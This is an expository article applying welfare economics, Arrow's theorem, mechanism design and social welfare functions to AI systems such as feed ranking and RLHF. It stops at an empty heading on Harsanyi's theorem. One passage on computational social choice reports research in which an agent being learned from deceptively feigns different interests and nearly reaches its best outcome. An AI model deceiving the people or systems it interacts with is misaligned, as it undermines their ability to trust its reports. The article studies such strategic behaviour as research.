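# Welfare Economics, Social Choice and Mechanism Design Applied to AI Systems with Conflicting Interests

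## Background: objectives, interests and private information

Welfare economics, social choice theory and mechanism design are three branches of economic theory about groups whose members want different things. Economists developed them with taxes, elections and auctions in mind. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence for two reasons. An AI system usually pursues one measurable goal, while the people it affects have many different goals. Those people also know things about themselves that the system's designer cannot observe.

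### One feed, several interests

Facebook's Feed is a small example of the problem. Its owner, Meta, has published an outline of how the ranking works. The system gathers the posts that a user could see from friends, groups and pages. More than 100 models then predict what the user will do with each post, such as click on it, comment, share it or watch the video to the end. The system combines these predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts the posts by it. It then mixes in recommended posts from elsewhere and, finally, advertisements.

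Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta describes the relevance score as an estimate of what users will find valuable, and some of the models draw on surveys that ask whether a post was "worth your time". The owner's and users' interests overlap a good deal, because a feed that users hate loses its audience, but they are not the same. Users also differ in what they want to see. One wants political news, while another wants photographs of a niece and no politics.

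Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured how far a platform's interests can diverge from those of its users. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then judged all the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking chose, yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking.

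Those figures describe an old system. Twitter, now X, released new ranking code on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), but the general design remains the same. X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

### What the system maximises

An objective function is the numerical quantity that engineers build an AI system to maximise or minimise. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes the objective of a prediction model as an average loss,

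E[ℓ(g(X), Y)].

X is the information the system has about a case (this user, this post), Y is what happens (a click or no click), g(X) is the prediction, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for being wrong, such as the square of the error. E is the average over new cases. Training starts from a model with many adjustable numbers. The computer runs the model on past cases, calculates which small changes to those numbers would lower the loss, makes them and repeats the process. Engineers hold back some of the data to check the result, since a model can fit past cases closely and still predict new ones badly.

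Ranking posts in a feed takes a second objective besides prediction, a score that combines the predictions using weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models predict click and reply probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, respectively, for a quarrelsome post, and 0.30 and 0.02 for a friend's photograph. If a reply counts ten times as much as a click, the quarrelsome post scores 1.2 and the photograph 0.5. If replies and clicks count the same, the photograph wins by 0.32 to 0.30. The order changes only because the weights do, and no amount of data about clicks can determine what the weights should be. In practice, as Milli and colleagues note, platforms run experiments to find the ranking that best keeps users coming back.

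Chatbots get much of their objective from people's judgements. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They adjust it until the gap between two scores reflects how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, points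 out that the people who compare the answers may disagree. In the standard procedure, the reward model still gives each answer one score.

### Welfare economics

Welfare economics is the study of who gains from a change, who loses, and how to weigh the gains against the losses. The participants are all the people, organisations and AI agents with their own interest in the outcome. Economists call all of these "agents", but in computing an AI agent is a system that takes actions, often on behalf of a person or company. A participant's utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for them, according to their own preferences.

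Ordinal preferences only rank the options. If Ana prefers a quiet feed to a mixed one and a mixed one to an angry one, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and the utilities 100, 2, 1 represent the same ordinal preferences. Cardinal preferences also include the size of the gaps between options, so the second set of numbers would mean that Ana prefers quiet to mixed much more strongly than she prefers mixed to angry. Comparing Ana's gaps with Boris's requires the further assumption that both scales use the same unit. One common unit is money. In Kasy's example, a person who is indifferent between two apples and 3 euros values the apples at 3 euros. Economists can sometimes infer such values from people's choices.

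That method assumes that people choose what is best for them. In Kasy's account of the standard framework, utility is both what people maximise when they choose and what counts as good for them. The Twitter audit makes it hard to treat clicks as a measure of both. The Stanford University chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are available and infers that this person wants more of them. Surveys have problems too, because people can describe the reader they would like to be. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they valued, anger fell, but the feed may have shifted further towards opinions the users already held.

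A Pareto improvement makes at least one participant better off and nobody worse off, so judging it doesn't require weighing gains against losses. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such improvement is possible. Fixing a bug that shows everyone the same post twice is probably a Pareto improvement. Replacing the engagement ranking with a chronological one almost certainly isn't, because some users gain, others miss the old feed, and the owner may lose advertising revenue. Kasy thinks nearly everything AI systems do creates both winners and losers. Judging such a change requires weighing the gains against the losses. A social welfare function is a rule for doing this, which combines everyone's individual welfare into one measure of how well the group is doing.

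### Social choice

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. An aggregation rule is any procedure that does this, and the most obvious one is majority voting. For example, three users could vote on three designs for a shared feed.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | A | B | C |
| User 2 | B | C | A |
| User 3 | C | A | B |

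Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Users 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preference therefore forms a cycle, even though each user's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, published this paradox in 1785.

Because of the cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes decides which design wins. Suppose the group votes on two designs and then puts the winner against the third. If the first vote is A against B, C wins overall. If it is B against C, A wins, and if it is A against C, B wins.

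Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid this. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form, and in plain words they are these:

- The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking of the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
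- If everybody prefers one alternative to another, so does the group ranking.
- There is no dictator, that is, no single person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case.
- The group's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anybody puts a third.

Arrow's theorem says that with three or more alternatives, and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

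The Borda count, a familiar voting rule, violates the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second. In the table above, every design gets three points, so A and C tie. Suppose user 1 switches to B, A, C; user 2 to C, A, B; and user 3 to B, C, A. User 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. But the new totals are four for B, three for C and two for A, so C now ranks above A. The group's ranking of A and C changed only because users changed where they ranked B, which the condition forbids.

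Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgements, and people have argued ever since about what the theorem proves. The political scientist William Riker and his followers took it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that no decent procedure should have to satisfy all five conditions at once. The reply seems stronger for the designer of an AI system, at least where the designer can learn more than rankings. Arrow let his rules use only ordinal information because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. The Indian economist Amartya Sen later widened the framework to allow cardinal utilities and comparisons of utility between people. The theorem also need not hold when some combinations of rankings never come up. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, a rule doesn't have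 to handle rankings in which someone prefers a smaller slice.

### Mechanism design

So far we have assumed that everyone's preferences are known. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules when participants act in their own interest and hold private information, which is information they have but the designer cannot observe, such as their preferences or costs.

*Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's popular account of mechanism design, uses the sale of a piano to show why people misreport their private values. Erika owns a piano that is worth x to her and y to Peter. Neither knows the other's value, which could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each writes down a price, and if Peter's is higher than Erika's, they trade at the midpoint. If both wrote down their true values, the piano would change hands exactly when Peter values it more. But Erika does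 better by asking for a little more than x, because she loses only sales that would have gained her very little and gets a better price in all the others. Peter offers a little less than y for the same reason.

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. In the best one that Chatterjee and Samuelson found for this game in 1983, Erika asks for two-thirds of x plus 1/4, and Peter offers two-thirds of y plus 1/12. They trade only if y exceeds x by at least 1/4. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.5, she asks for 0.45 and he offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have made them 0.2 better off in total.

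A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what participants may report or do, and which outcome and payments follow. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) traces the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. The piano bargain and an election are both mechanisms. A feed is one too, if clicks, posts and presses of the "show less" button count as messages. Some users know that these messages affect the outcome. Meta gives less detail about the signals it uses to detect problematic posts, to make the system harder to abuse.

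A mechanism is strategyproof when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, states the condition formally. Write θᵢ for participant i's true private information, θᵢ′ for any false report, θ₋ᵢ for everyone else's reports, F for the rule that picks the outcome and uᵢ for the participant's utility. Then for every participant and every possible set of reports,

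uᵢ(F(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(F(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ).

The piano bargain fails this test, but a posted price passes it. The price is fixed at 0.5 in advance, and each side says yes or no. Peter should say yes if the piano is worth more than 0.5 to him and no if it is worth less, whatever Erika does. The drawback is that a piano worth 0.1 to her and 0.4 to him goes unsold. Strategyproofness can therefore reduce the gains from trade. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the posted price captures 75% of the possible gains on average, while the two-price bargain captures about 84%, even with shading.

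The revelation principle narrows the search for the best mechanism, which would otherwise have to cover an unlimited number of possible rules. In a direct mechanism, participants simply report their private information. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism with an equilibrium in which participants report truthfully and reach the same outcome.

The piano example is enough to show the proof. Suppose Erika and Peter each report a value to a machine, which then plays their original strategies for them under the old rules. If Erika reports 0.3, for instance, the machine submits her usual shaded price of 0.45. If she could gain by reporting 0.4 instead, she could have gained in the original game by asking for the price that goes with 0.4. She could not, because her original strategy was already her best reply to Peter's. The same argument applies to Peter, so both report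 truthfully, and the same sales go through at the same prices. The machine is strategyproof if the original strategies were best whatever the other side did. Here they were best only against each other, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

This is why designers can consider only truthful mechanisms, which can achieve any result that another mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The same reasoning also makes it possible to prove that no mechanism can achieve a certain result. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that no truthful direct mechanism can ensure a sale whenever Peter values the piano more, and only then, if both parties may walk away and no outsider subsidises the deal. By the revelation principle, no other mechanism can either. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the most that any mechanism could achieve, which in the piano example is the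 same 84%.

Participants answer the truthful mechanism honestly because its rules already include the shading, so the sales that shading prevented are still lost. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also points out that the revelation principle guarantees only that one equilibrium gives the intended result. The same mechanism may have worse equilibria, and participants could settle into one of those. In 1977, Eric Maskin gave the first general solution to this problem, a theory of when a designer can find rules under which every equilibrium is good.

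## What standard machine learning leaves out

In a 2023 talk, Kasy said that economics and machine learning both use optimisation and probability. Economics, "unlike AI and ML", also considers several participants at once, with unequal endowments (what each has to begin with), conflicting interests and private information. Kasy concluded that welfare economics and social choice theory are natural frameworks for thinking about AI's effects on society.

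Two years earlier, Kasy (2021) had made the point more sharply in *Social foundations for statistics and machine learning*, arguing that both fields rest on a theory of one person deciding alone under uncertainty. That theory, he argued, cannot explain why medical researchers have to register their analysis plans before they see the data. Registration is pointless for a lone decision-maker, because choosing the best rule in advance is equivalent to choosing the best action for each possible dataset. It makes sense when an analyst wants a particular conclusion and a reader cannot see which results the analyst left out.

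Kasy's 2024 chapter starts from four premises. The first three are that AI systems maximise a measurable objective, that they create winners and losers, and that judging them means weighing the gains against the losses. The fourth is that only democratic control of the objectives, and of the data and computing behind them, can resolve the social issues that AI raises.

Kasy expanded the argument into a book, *The Means of Prediction*, in 2025. The central point, as Kasy (2026) puts it in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, is that people who object to an AI system usually object to its objective, and seldom to its failure to meet that objective. One can accept the account of winners and losers and still doubt that democratic control is the only remedy.

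### One maximiser at a time

The 2024 chapter writes out what each main branch of machine learning maximises, so anyone can check the claim against the formulas. Take a bank. Supervised learning gives it a forecast of who will repay, by minimising the average loss E[ℓ(g(X), Y)]. The bank then has to decide whom to lend to, a problem known as targeted treatment assignment. It maximises

E[h(X) · (Y − c)],

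where h(X) is 1 if the bank lends to an applicant with characteristics X and 0 if it doesn't, Y is what the bank gets back, and c is what the loan costs it. The best rule is to lend whenever the predicted Y is at least c. The bank only sees repayments from people it lent to, and statisticians have worked hard on the bias this can create. But that is a difficulty for the bank. Suppose two applicants would each pay back 104 on a loan that costs 100. One needs the money to keep a shop open and the other wants a second car. The formula scores each loan as 4.

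Some systems have to learn while they act. In a multi-armed bandit problem (the name comes from slot machines), cases arrive one after another, the system chooses an action for each, and it tries to maximise the average outcome over T cases,

(1/T) · Σ Yᵢ.

An online shop that experiments with prices is a typical example. It has to balance charging the price that has earned the most so far against trying others that might earn more. Y is the shop's profit, and it doesn't include what customers lose by paying more. This setup also leaves out customers who refuse to buy today to bring tomorrow's price down.

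Reinforcement learning covers cases where an action also changes the situation that follows. Its central quantity is Q(X, W), the future reward the system can expect if it takes action W in situation X. This satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(X, W) = E[Y + Q(X′, W′)],

where Y is the immediate reward, X′ and W′ are the next situation and action, and E averages over what may follow from X and W. Kasy's examples are chess and Go, in which most moves earn nothing at once but change the chance of winning later. These games do have a second player, which makes them awkward examples for his claim. In the equation, though, the opponent is only part of what turns one board position into the next. That works while the opponent's habits stay the same. If the opponent studies the program and changes tactics, the equation no longer describes the game.

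Language models fit the pattern too. On Kasy's 2026 account, next-word prediction and human feedback together give them a single weighted objective.

There is an obvious reply to all this, which is that Y can be anything. A public lender could define Y as the total benefit to borrowers and lender together, and the same algorithm would maximise that. Two computer scientists, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that ordinary machine learning already amounts to something similar. They write social welfare as

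E[w(x) · u(x, y)],

where u is the utility of a person with characteristics x and outcome y, and w is the weight that a planner gives that person. Set every weight to 1, and let utility be 1 when the model's prediction about the person is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The formula is now plain accuracy. Anyone who maximises accuracy has therefore taken a position on whose interests count: a correct prediction is worth the same to everybody.

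Maximising accuracy can fail to maximise total welfare when some people gain more than others from a correct prediction. Suppose a model can be right about group A, 60 people who each gain 1 from a correct prediction, or group B, 40 people who each gain 3, but not both. Serving A gives higher accuracy, but serving B produces total welfare of 120 instead of 60. The designer could correct this by weighting each prediction by its value to the user, but only the users know those values. If everyone in A claims a value of 3, the group's reported total rises to 180, so the weighted model serves A and produces actual welfare of 60.

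The formulas support Kasy's argument best on strategic behavior. Y can include other people's interests, provided somebody decides how to weigh them. It can't include people's strategic responses to the rule that the system learns, because the average is taken over a fixed population whose reports and characteristics don't depend on that rule. More data of the same kind won't help either, because larger samples reduce statistical uncertainty but generally leave information asymmetry unchanged, as Jordan (2025) points out in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*. Data on a million more borrowers makes a repayment forecast more precise, but if users have a reason to exaggerate, collecting reports from more of them doesn't correct the exaggeration.

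### Explaining the algorithm or the objective

Kasy applies the argument to debates about fairness, privacy, value alignment and explainability. The explainability debate is usually about which algorithms are simple enough for a person to follow. He thinks that what counts as "simple" changes, and that a rejected job applicant and the general public need different explanations.

Kasy argues that a job applicant who asks "why was I rejected?" is asking a poorly defined question, even if the whole decision rule is disclosed, because any outcome has many causes. The applicant can instead ask "Would I have got the job with another year's experience?", which does have an answer. That answer is easier to get from an algorithm than from a hiring manager, because someone with access can rerun the algorithm on the altered application. Large neural networks are harder to explain because they combine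 many characteristics in complex ways. One proposal is to give people a simple approximation that holds for cases close to their own.

The public wants to debate the rule itself, so Kasy asks for openness about the objective, the actions the system can choose from, possibly the data, and how well the system does by its own measure. A hiring model may have millions of parameters but a one-line objective, such as expected contribution to profit, which people can debate without knowing any computer science. In the book he adds that different algorithms for the same prediction problem will give roughly the same predictions. Autor (2026), an MIT economist who reviewed the book, agrees and remarks that people can vote on who has right of way at a crossing without being automotive engineers.

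In another review, *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) objects that knowing a network's objective doesn't reveal what the network has learned. A model that predicts exam results may rely on a hidden proxy or a coincidence in its training data, and publishing all its parameters would not make this intelligible. That seems right, and it also weakens the point about similar predictions. Two models can have the same error rate but make their mistakes about different people, which matters a great deal to those people. Openness about objectives is enough for a debate over what a system should be for, but finding out whether and how the system does that still takes technical work on the algorithm.

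Tao also criticizes the book for focusing mostly on systems that predict, when much of AI now writes and acts. Persuasive text and synthetic media can change what citizens want before they vote on any objectives. This is as much a problem for Kasy's economics as for machine learning, because the utility framework generally takes preferences as given.

### Automation

Labour economists usually study automation with a production function,

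Y = y(N₁, …, N_J, K₁, …, K_M, A).

Now y is total output, the Ns are the numbers of workers of each type, the Ks are the amounts of each kind of equipment, and A is the state of technology. In a competitive labour market, the wage of each type of worker equals what one more of them would add to output, ∂y/∂Nⱼ. New technology can raise total output while reducing what one more worker of a given type would add. Suppose robots raise an economy's output from 1,000 to 1,200, but cut what one more packer would add from 8 to 6. Packers' wages then fall by a quarter, even though output has grown by a fifth. Economists have used this framework to explain why the wages of American graduates rose relative to those of other workers and, later, why demand fell for clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the income range.

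Kasy objects that the framework can fit almost any history after the fact, applies to any technology, and does not explain how people's choices change A. He would ask who chooses an automated system's objective, who controls the data, and who controls the hardware and software. He borrows an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Where unions prevent firms from cutting wages or dismissing workers at will, replacing people with machines saves less money. Firms may then earn more by training their workers and buying technology that makes those workers more productive. Kasy therefore wants workers to have a say in what data a firm collects and what its systems maximise.

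He offers these questions as a complement to the production function, which is probably the right way to take them, since they don't estimate how far any wage will move. Autor raises a different doubt, whether the book's arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general. This is a little awkward for Kasy, who criticizes the production function for not being specific to AI. Autor's own answer is that AI companies have enclosed a commons. People spent decades putting writing and pictures online without payment, and companies now own models that were trained on that material and may displace those people.

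### The computer scientists who study conflict

Taken literally, the 2023 slide is wrong about AI as a field. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2024), a leading textbook, has a whole chapter on decisions among several participants, including sections on game theory and collective decisions. Kasy takes his definition of AI, the construction of rational agents that maximise a performance measure, from an older edition, which already covered game theory and mechanism design.

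The research literature is also large. Kampouridis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2022) survey their own group's part of it, at the University of Essex, in *Multi-Agent Systems for Computational Economics and Finance*. One branch, algorithmic game theory, studies how quickly a computer can find an equilibrium and how much welfare is lost there. The price of anarchy measures this loss by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best outcome a central planner could impose. For example, 60 drivers might choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes, and the narrow one takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If everyone takes the narrow road, nobody gains by switching, and the drivers spend 3,600 minutes in total. A planner who sent half of them each way would cut the total to 2,700 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 3,600/2,700, or 4/3.

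In computational social choice, the Essex group studies voters who have private values for the options but report only rankings. The group has also studied strategic responses, which the bandit formula leaves out. When one participant learns how to act by watching another's responses, the one being watched can respond as if it had different interests. Kampouridis and colleagues report that, in several versions of this game, the deceiver can always get close to the best result available to it.

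*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes decades of similar work, including research on auctions and negotiation in the 1990s and early 2000s. Dafoe, Hughes and their colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, wrote from the perspective of deep learning and reinforcement learning. They partly support Kasy, because they expected much of the research on multiple participants to deal with cases where everyone wants the same thing. They called for more work on mixed motives, where interests only partly overlap and participants have reasons to deceive each other.

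### The narrower claim, and the work since 2025

Kasy acknowledged such work at the end of his 2021 talk, noting that other authors, some of them computer scientists, were exploring related ideas. His claim still holds for machine learning in particular, where standard objectives have a single maximiser and the tools for handling conflict belong to neighbouring subfields. The layout of Russell and Norvig's textbook is consistent with this. Its chapter on several participants is outside the part on machine learning, and no section heading in that part mentions games or collective decisions. Jordan, a prominent machine-learning researcher, similarly argues that algorithmic game theory joins economics to computation but makes only limited use of statistical inference.

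One of Jordan's examples shows how the pieces might work together. A marketplace tests products before admitting them, and suppliers know better than the marketplace which of their products are bad. Suppose a supplier pays a fee of 1 to enter the test, and a bad product passes by luck 5% of the time. If a pass is worth 20, submitting a bad product earns nothing on average. If a pass is worth 50, it earns 1.5 on average, so suppliers will submit many bad products. Jordan describes a 2024 proof by Stephen Bates and colleagues that contracts of this kind deter bad products exactly when every option is an "e-value", a payoff that averages no more than the fee if the product is bad.

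An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review a more direct repair, which puts the temptation to lie into the training objective. Take a mechanism with adjustable numbers θ, and a participant i whose true value is vᵢ. The participant's regret is

max over v̂ᵢ of uᵢ(v̂ᵢ, v₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ; θ),

the most that i could gain by reporting some false value v̂ᵢ. In the piano sale, if Erika's value is 0.3 and Peter honestly writes 0.5, honesty gets her a price of 0.4 and a gain of 0.1. Asking for just under 0.5 would gain her almost 0.2, so her regret is about 0.1. A mechanism is strategyproof if regret is zero for every participant in every case.

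During training, one procedure searches for bidders' most profitable lies while another adjusts θ to raise revenue and keep regret low. Researchers have used this method to recover known optimal auctions and to beat strong existing designs in settings where the optimum is unknown. But the search can miss some lies, so an auction that looks truthful in training may still let bidders profit from lying.

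Progress on ordinary prediction is more limited. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) adds payments to supervised learning to deal with users' private values, the problem with groups A and B. Total payments are bounded by a constant for stable algorithms that learn linear classifiers, but it is not known whether this holds for deep neural networks. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Rosenfeld and Xu still describe research on strategic users as mostly theoretical, and say that most work on aligning language models maximises a single reward. The theory is now much closer to what Kasy asked for, but the usual way of training a model seems to have changed much less.

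## Adding up gains and losses: social welfare functions

Suppose a platform changes how it ranks its feed. To judge whether the change is good or bad for society, we have to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure each person's welfare, and how to combine the results. Kasy takes these decisions in that order, and any of them can reverse the conclusion.

The platform's users are the obvious people to include, but a feed that affects how they vote also affects neighbours who have never opened it. Kasy asks whether "society" means a country's citizens or everyone who lives there, and whether foreigners, future generations and animals should count too. AI developers can settle this question without noticing. When they train a model to maximise an average over a dataset, they give zero weight to anyone missing from the data. A bank's loan records, for instance, leave out people who never applied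 because they expected a refusal.

### Measuring one person's welfare

Economists usually use utility, so person i's welfare is the highest utility available within their set of options Cᵢ:

Vᵢ = max over c in Cᵢ of uᵢ(c).

A new technology changes Vᵢ by changing the options, while the preferences in uᵢ stay fixed. This implies that an extra option never makes a person worse off, because they can ignore it. But someone who deletes an app to stop themselves using it may be better off without the option.

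*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt that preferences measure welfare. One comes from Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people adapt their preferences to what is available. After years of being turned down for skilled work, someone may stop wanting it. A job site that then shows this person only warehouse shifts fully satisfies their preferences. AI systems can also change people's preferences, so a system built to satisfy them may end up shifting them toward things that are easier to provide.

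Asking people directly helps only if the question is the right one. In an example from Tan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. That is decent evidence that they would enjoy it, but weak evidence that they would want the developer to build it once they had considered the effect on authors. Another remedy is to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This corrects for mistakes, but it doesn't help with a person whose tastes have changed through addiction or pressure, because the new tastes may be just as well informed as the old ones.

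Other measures do not use preferences. The philosopher John Rawls used primary goods, which are resources useful for almost any purpose: health, rights, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Sen used capabilities, the options a person can choose from given all their constraints. Two people who see the same 50 vacancies on a job site get the same resources from it, but if one has no car and can reach only ten of the workplaces, that person has fewer capabilities.

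Resources are also easier to compare between people. If welfare means satisfied desires, keeping two people equally well off costs far more for someone who is content only with caviar than for someone who is content with cheap food. Measuring resources avoids that result, but somebody then has to decide which resources count.

### Three ways to combine welfare

The last step is to apply a social welfare function, F(V₁, …, Vₙ). Kasy points out that this framework already excludes some views, such as judging a society by its national greatness or holding that any result of voluntary exchange is just. It still leaves a great deal open. The table gives invented welfare levels for three people under three feeds.

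| | Ana | Boris | Chloe | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| Feed 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 126 | 3 |
| Feed 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 64 | 4 |

The utilitarian sum picks Feed 1, the Nash product (after the mathematician John Nash) picks Feed 2, and the Rawlsian minimum picks Feed 3. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats all three rules as members of one family, which we can write as

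F = ((V₁^α + … + Vₙ^α)/n)^(1/α).

When α = 1, this is the average, which ranks feeds the same way as the sum. As α approaches 0, it ranks them the same way as the product, and as α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. A lower α gives more weight to people who are badly off.

Each rule has a drawback. Maximizing the sum leaves Chloe at 1. Maximizing the minimum ignores everyone except the worst-off person, so it would reject a feed that gave Ana and Boris 100 each if Chloe got 3.9. Maximizing the product requires positive numbers and a meaningful zero. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) scales its estimated utilities up to a minimum of 1 before multiplying them. Adjustments like this can change the ranking. If we add 10 to every welfare level in the table, the product becomes higher for Feed 1 than for Feed 2 (3,971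 to 3,536), although every gap between the feeds is unchanged.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI models in two-player games, mainly reports results for the sum because the three rules largely agree. They can differ in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve, but if only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 either way, but the minimum and the product are both higher when both swerve.

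### What a loss weighs

Most decisions are about changes to an existing system. If the change is small, its effect on social welfare is

dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ, where ωᵢ = ∂F/∂Vᵢ.

Here dVᵢ is the gain or loss to person i, and ωᵢ is that person's welfare weight, which is how much social welfare rises per unit of a small gain to them. Starting from Feed 2, the sum gives everyone the same weight. The product gives weights in proportion to 1/Vᵢ, so a small gain for Chloe counts 7/3 times as much as the same gain for Ana. The minimum gives all the weight to Chloe.

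Suppose a ranking change is worth +6, +3 and −5 euros to three people. With equal weights of 1, social welfare rises by 4 and the change looks good. If the loser's weight is 3 and the others' weights stay at 1, social welfare changes by 9 − 15 = −6 and the change looks bad. The change lowers social welfare whenever the loser's weight is above 9/5, or 1.8.

One way to judge whether a weight of 1.8 is large is to assume that utility is the logarithm of income, so that an extra euro is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If the two winners each earn 3,600 euros a month, the loser's weight is 1.8 at an income of 2,000 euros. If the loser earns less than that, their loss outweighs the winners' gains. Utilitarians originally reasoned this way and gave more weight to the poor. Some work in law and economics instead adds up euros, so that a euro for a billionaire counts the same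 as a euro for a starving person, which Kasy calls "very anti-egalitarian".

Economists have tried to avoid choosing weights. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed testing whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In our example, the winners could pay the loser 5 euros and keep 4. If they actually paid slightly more than 5, everyone would gain and nobody would need weights. But the test doesn't require any payment, and without one it only compares total gains and losses in euros.

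Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, criticises the use of this idea in cost-benefit analysis, which often measures gains by what people are willing to pay. Richer people can pay more, so their interests get more weight. Manski cites a review of criminal-justice policy by the economists Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who note that such an analysis would support moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael still defend the method as a main input to policy, provided that someone also studies fairness.

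No choice of weights is neutral. Adding up euros gives everyone's euro a weight of 1, and accepting only Pareto improvements leaves us unable to judge the ranking change. Manski also warns that economists may pick a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour. Publishing the threshold partly remedies this, because readers who know that the conclusion changes at 1.8 can apply their own weights.

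A decision can also be used to infer the weights that would justify it. If the platform makes the ranking change, it acts as if the loser's weight were at most 1.8. If it then rejects another change worth +4, +2 and −5 to the same people, it acts as if that weight were at least 1.2. Kasy suggests that weights inferred this way measure effective social power.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to automate the inference for the family of rules with the parameter α. Its algorithms learn from a policymaker's ratings of outcomes, or from choices between pairs of outcomes, and the number of examples they need stays manageable even if some judgements are noisy. The method assumes that the effects on each person are known. If a platform ignored the loser's 5 euros only because it never measured them, it would wrongly appear not to care about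 the loser.

### A way past Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that also using the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to escape it if there is no common scale. Suppose option P gives Ana a utility of 3 and Boris 0, while option Q gives Ana 0 and Boris 2. P has the larger sum. But if nothing ties Boris's scale to Ana's, we could equally well multiply all his numbers by 10, and then Q has the larger sum.

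Comparing welfare between people lets us avoid Arrow's impossibility result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the minimum rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions if we can tell who is worse off, and the sum satisfies them if we can tell how large Ana's gain is relative to Boris's loss. Unlike the Borda count, the sum ranks two options using only people's welfare under those two.

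Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider such comparisons the most promising way out of Arrow's result. Comparisons can also narrow the choice of rule. Deschamps and Gevers (1978) studied the case where we can compare both levels and gains, and added conditions such as treating people alike, ignoring people whom a decision doesn't affect, and a minimal concern for equity. They proved that only two kinds of rule meet these conditions, the sum (with some freedom over ties) and leximin, which is the minimum rule with ties broken by looking at the next-worst-off person. The product fails because it also needs a meaningful zero.

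This leaves the problem of making the comparisons. Some are easy, and Tan and colleagues give the example of weighing one person's inconvenience at wearing a mask against another's severe illness. They argue that harder cases need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Rescaling everyone's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1 gives a user who barely cares as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. It also brings back the Borda problem, since a change in how someone feels about a third option can stretch their scale and reverse the group's ranking of the other two.

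### Harsanyi's theorem

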